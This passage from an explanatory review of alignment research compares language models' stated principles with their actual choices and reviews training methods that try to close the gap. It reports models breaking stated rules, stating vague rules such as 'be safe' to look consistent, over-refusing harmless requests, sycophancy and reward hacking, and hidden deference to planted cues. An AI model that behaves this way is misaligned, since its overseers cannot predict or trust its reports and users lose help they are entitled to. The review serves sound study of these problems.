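which is the same probability as before anyone asked. An interviewer who asks every applicant "Are you honest?" has the same problem. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, their say-do gap is really just the rate at which the agents broke the rules.

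The agents' behavior varied even though their promises didn't. When the researchers removed the role description and memories, Gemma's rate of following the rules fell by 5.8 points, but it still stated a strong commitment every time. The same change made no clear difference to the other two models.

The models rank in the same order on average commitment score as on compliance, which might suggest that the difference between a 4 and a 5 is meaningful. But with three models and differences of less than a tenth of a point, this could easily be chance. A better test would be whether runs rated 4 broke more rules than runs rated 5, but the paper does not report this.

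These gaps are smaller than those in the other studies, but harder to excuse. The rules were in the prompt and each case had options marked in advance as compliant, so it is less plausible that the agents had good reason to follow another principle. But the agents kept to the rule in at least 93% of runs with their promise still in view. We don't know whether the promise helped, because every version of the experiment included the question about commitment.

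Questions about particular scenarios might be more useful. For example, a weak agent might answer badly if asked, "Would you skip the identity check if your manager asked and the deadline was in an hour?" Kang and colleagues suggest such questions but haven't tested them.

### When a stated principle predicts a choice

A stated principle can predict a model's choices only if the model could have stated a different one and its choices also vary. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the ten models made almost identical choices across the dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 or more, so any differences in their stated values could not have predicted which model would choose what.

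The statement should also reflect a settled preference. The department can check this by asking the question in several wordings and accepting "it depends" as an answer. If the model says it depends, the department should ask what it depends on. The model might then add an exception to "experience comes first," such as "unless the applicant has a record of dishonesty," which would cover A's firing.

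A principle probably predicts a model's actions best when it is narrow and in the model's context. When Huang and colleagues named a single value and told four models to pick the action that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 91.3% for human experts on a sample. Asking the models to act as a person who strongly held the value lowered their accuracy only slightly. So models can usually apply a principle when told which one to use, and misapplication can't explain most of the larger gaps between stated principles and actions.

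Keeping general preferences in view is less dependable, and the model must still decide which one applies. Models tend to stick to an answer they can see, which is why Gu and colleagues used a new conversation for each question. But when Mahajan and colleagues put models' stated preferences in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), the models' choices in dilemmas about AI risk did not reliably become more consistent with those preferences.

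Without training the model to close the gap, the department can compare the model's stated principle with its choices on last year's applications, including pairs with the applicants' strengths swapped. If the principle and the choices disagree, the choices better predict what the model will do this year, since they change less when someone rewords the question.

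## Training models to match what they say and what they do

Training can close the gap between a model's stated principle and its choices by changing either one. If the police department's model states that experience matters most but usually picks the more educated applicant, a developer can train it to state that it favors education or to pick the applicant with more experience. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) calls the first approach self-description and the second self-alignment.

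They trace the gap to how developers usually train models, which is by scoring one answer at a time. A statement of principle scores well if it sounds sensible, and a choice scores well if it looks reasonable. Neither score depends on whether the principle and the choice agree.

### Rewarding agreement

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that compares what a model says it will do with what it does. In their main experiment, they asked Llama 3.1 8B for its rule on handling a certain kind of request, such as requests involving personal information. The rule had to name what the model would not write, what it would write and under what conditions. In a separate conversation, the model answered an actual request of that kind. It could not see its rule while answering, or its answer while writing the rule.

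The researchers drew eight versions of the rule and eight of the answer. They scored each rule by how well it fitted the model's most likely answer, and each answer by how well it fitted the most likely rule. Training then made the better-scoring versions more likely. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls which side changes:

loss = λ × behavior loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

When λ is 0, only the rules change, which the researchers call explanation training. When λ is 1, only the answers change, which they call behavior training. They also tried setting λ to 0.5.

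They first tested explanation training on a task where they could measure agreement exactly. They taught Llama to imitate 100 biased coins, each with its own name and probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model saw only sample flips and never the probability. It then had to state a probability p for a coin, and its score depended on how well p predicted its own h heads and t tails:

score = (h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

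If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, it scores −0.61 for stating a 0.7 probability of heads, −0.69 for stating 0.5 and −0.76 for stating 0.9. The accurate answer scores highest, and the model cannot give a vague one.

Training on 40 coins improved the match between stated and actual probabilities on ten other coins, from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of 90 coins reached 0.62 on the same ten. Ten coins are too few to compare 0.64 and 0.62 closely, but the model trained on 40 coins had clearly done more than memorize 40 separate answers.

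### Changing the rule or changing the behavior

In the main experiment, Llama itself judged the answers, because no formula can score whether a refusal fits a rule written in ordinary language. Eight copies, each given different instructions, judged whether each answer complied with the stated rule. The training used 756 requests designed to test models against written principles, some of them from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

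| | Before training | Explanation training | Both | Behavior training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule implied refusal | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15% | under 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the first row, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the model's rules and wrote new requests close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Gemini had no part in the training, so the improvement doesn't come only from Llama judging itself favorably. The paper gives two different starting figures for ordinary requests, but with either one, behavior training at least tripled how often the model refused harmless requests.

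Gemini also predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without reading its rules. Pres and colleagues report how much the rules helped, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Before training, Gemini's predictions were right 73% of the time without the rules, and the gain from reading them was −0.09, which implies 71% accuracy with them. After explanation training, the gain was 0.81, which implies about 95% accuracy with the rules. After behavior training, the gain was −0.29: reading the rules lowered Gemini's accuracy from 78.5% to about 72%.

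That is surprising, because behavior training is supposed to make the model follow its rules. Pres and colleagues' main explanation is that the original rules were vague, so trying to satisfy them made the model more cautious in general. This fits with another result, in which the model did slightly better on Gemini's new requests than after behavior training when the researchers rewarded answers that Llama would endorse, without showing the jury any rule. The stated rule therefore doesn't seem to have contributed much to the improvement from behavior training.

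One request shows how different the two kinds of training can be. A user asked the model to read university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and flag minority candidates who might struggle with the program's traditional values. Before training, the model's rule prohibited content promoting discrimination, but the model agreed to do the analysis. After behavior training, it refused. After explanation training, it still agreed, but its rule prohibited only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives. The jury rated both results perfectly consistent.

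### Reporting weights that researchers planted

It is hard to judge whether a model describes itself accurately when nobody knows the right description. If a model says it values experience in a police officer, the answer sounds right because most people would value it, whether or not the model does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing how much weight the model would give each factor.

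The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small condo as a large one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in this training data.

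The researchers used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how closely the reports correlated with the estimated weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
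| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out common sense as an explanation, because the original models had plenty of it and their reports were almost useless. The models also couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

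Training in self-report also helped with preferences the researchers had not planted. When the models chose for new characters, such as picking a cereal for Jean Valjean, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is closer to the police department's situation but a weaker test, because a sensible guess about what Jean Valjean would like may well match the model's choice.

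A model may report its planted weights accurately without examining how it decides. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes how this could happen. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught the model to choose small condos for him and to describe him as someone who likes small condos. The description would be true, but it might not change if the choices later did. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. For the department, it would mean that a self-report that was accurate on last year's applications could be wrong on an unfamiliar kind of application.

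### Reasoning from a written policy

Developers can also write the principles themselves and train the model to reason from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced this method for its o-series models, starting with o1. OpenAI put the relevant part of its safety policy into a model's prompt and had the model reason about the policy before answering. It kept the good examples, deleted the policy from their prompts, and fine-tuned a model on them, so that the model had to recall the policy without seeing it. In a second stage of training, OpenAI rewarded the model for answers that scored highly with another model that could read the policy.

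In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take untraceable payments for a porn site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, recalls that the policy prohibits helping people break the law, and refuses. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and other leading models while refusing fewer harmless requests.

Those comparisons don't show that the policy was responsible, since o1 differed from the other models in many ways. Someone could test this directly by training two copies of a model on policies that differ in one rule and checking whether the copies behave differently only where that rule applies. The later evidence is less direct than such a test would be.

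*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tested a procedure in which a model reasons about a behavioral policy and a safety policy, then revises its whole answer. Leaving out any step lowered performance, and a model that did not explicitly reason about the policies did worst. This suggests that reasoning about a policy helps, although leaving out a step also gave the model less opportunity to think.

Other evidence suggests that a model can learn to reason about a policy without reliably following it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open-weight models on policy reasoning written by other, mostly larger models. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about safety. The researchers then drew eight answers to each request that had led to an unsafe answer, and many of these requests got safe answers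 more than half the time.

The unsafe answers also resembled what the model would have produced before this training. The researchers therefore chose, from the eight answers, the one whose internal activations were least similar to the original model's. On average, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, although scores fell by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The model's earlier behavior therefore seems to persist alongside the new reasoning, at least in models this small. The problem may be less serious for OpenAI's models, which were much stronger and were trained on reasoning from models of the same kind.

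Simply exposing a model to text about good behavior seems to have less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent tests between models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The documents were not policies, and the models had not learned to reason from them before answering.

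### Cheap ways to agree

A model can become more consistent without becoming more principled, most easily by stating a rule that almost any behavior satisfies. Early versions of Self-CTRL often converged on "be safe" as the rule for every kind of request. The rule may have described the model's behavior accurately by the model's own idea of safety, but a reader couldn't use it to predict what the model would refuse.

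To discourage vague rules, Pres and colleagues required concrete conditions and gave the jurors opposing moral outlooks, such as accepting or rejecting utilitarianism. The jurors should then agree about a rule only if it is precise. But this works only if the training includes requests that the model refuses. A second model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly everything from the start, so vague and precise rules fitted its behavior about equally well. Explanation training therefore improved its rules much less than Llama's.

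A model can also easily match its stated rule by saying it will refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule did not prohibit, and continued to train the model on ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmless requests still rose to 10%, which suggests that these measures only partly worked.

Explanation training can also produce an accurate description of a bad rule, as in the admissions example. The researchers asked for accuracy, and an accurate description is useful to anyone who objects to the rule. Hase and Potts (2026) acknowledge this limit explicitly in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion to questions, then rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how the answer would change without the cue. After training,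 a model may defer to the professor as much as before, as long as it says so in its reasoning.

A model could try to please that scorer by always confessing to the cue's influence. Hase and Potts therefore used a measure that counts false confessions too:

score = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

If the model always says a cue influenced its answer and the scorer accepts this, the second share is 0, and so is the score. Training raised the score by about 35 points out of 100 in one of the larger models. However, the improvement did not carry over to cues against an answer, so the models had not learned to report every kind of influence. On ordinary variations of a question, with no planted cue, the scorer's predictions improved by only about 2 points.

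Self-CTRL's jury was less strict. Its instructions were to reject any rule that wasn't relevant to the request. But when a user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant final control over priorities, the jury unanimously accepted a rule against explaining how to hack credit card systems or commit suicide. The rule may have looked relevant because it began "For requests discussing capabilities, identity, emotions, or human control over AI".

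Gemini's tests are a useful check on this problem, but they don't fully remove it. A rule that mentions only extreme harms leads Gemini to write extreme requests, which Llama would probably have refused anyway. Some of the rise from 36% to 92% may therefore come from Llama stating narrower rules for what it will refuse. The researchers also chose their training settings using a small part of this test, which could slightly inflate the result.

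This was less of a concern for Plunkett and colleagues, because their model reported numbers, which can't be vague, and they compared those numbers with the model's choices instead of asking a judge whether they sounded right. In deliberative alignment, people write the policy, so the model can't weaken it, but the training still depends on a scorer. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, the same Llama Guard model filtered the training examples, rewarded the answers in the second stage and judged the final results, so any blind spot it had would affect all three.

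Rewarding consistency can even strengthen unwanted behavior. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that the same methods reduced reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, but increased sycophancy, where it tells users what they want to hear. This is probably because the training reinforces whatever a model does most consistently, and the models' sycophancy varied less across prompts than their reward hacking did.

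The police department could reduce this risk by using explanation training first and reading the model's new rule before changing any behavior. If the rule includes a preference for graduates of one academy, the department can delete that preference and train the model's choices to match the corrected rule. Pres and colleagues similarly suggest using accurate self-descriptions to find behavior that needs fixing. But their method can only describe behavior that comes up during training, so a bias that affects one application in a thousand may never appear in the rule.
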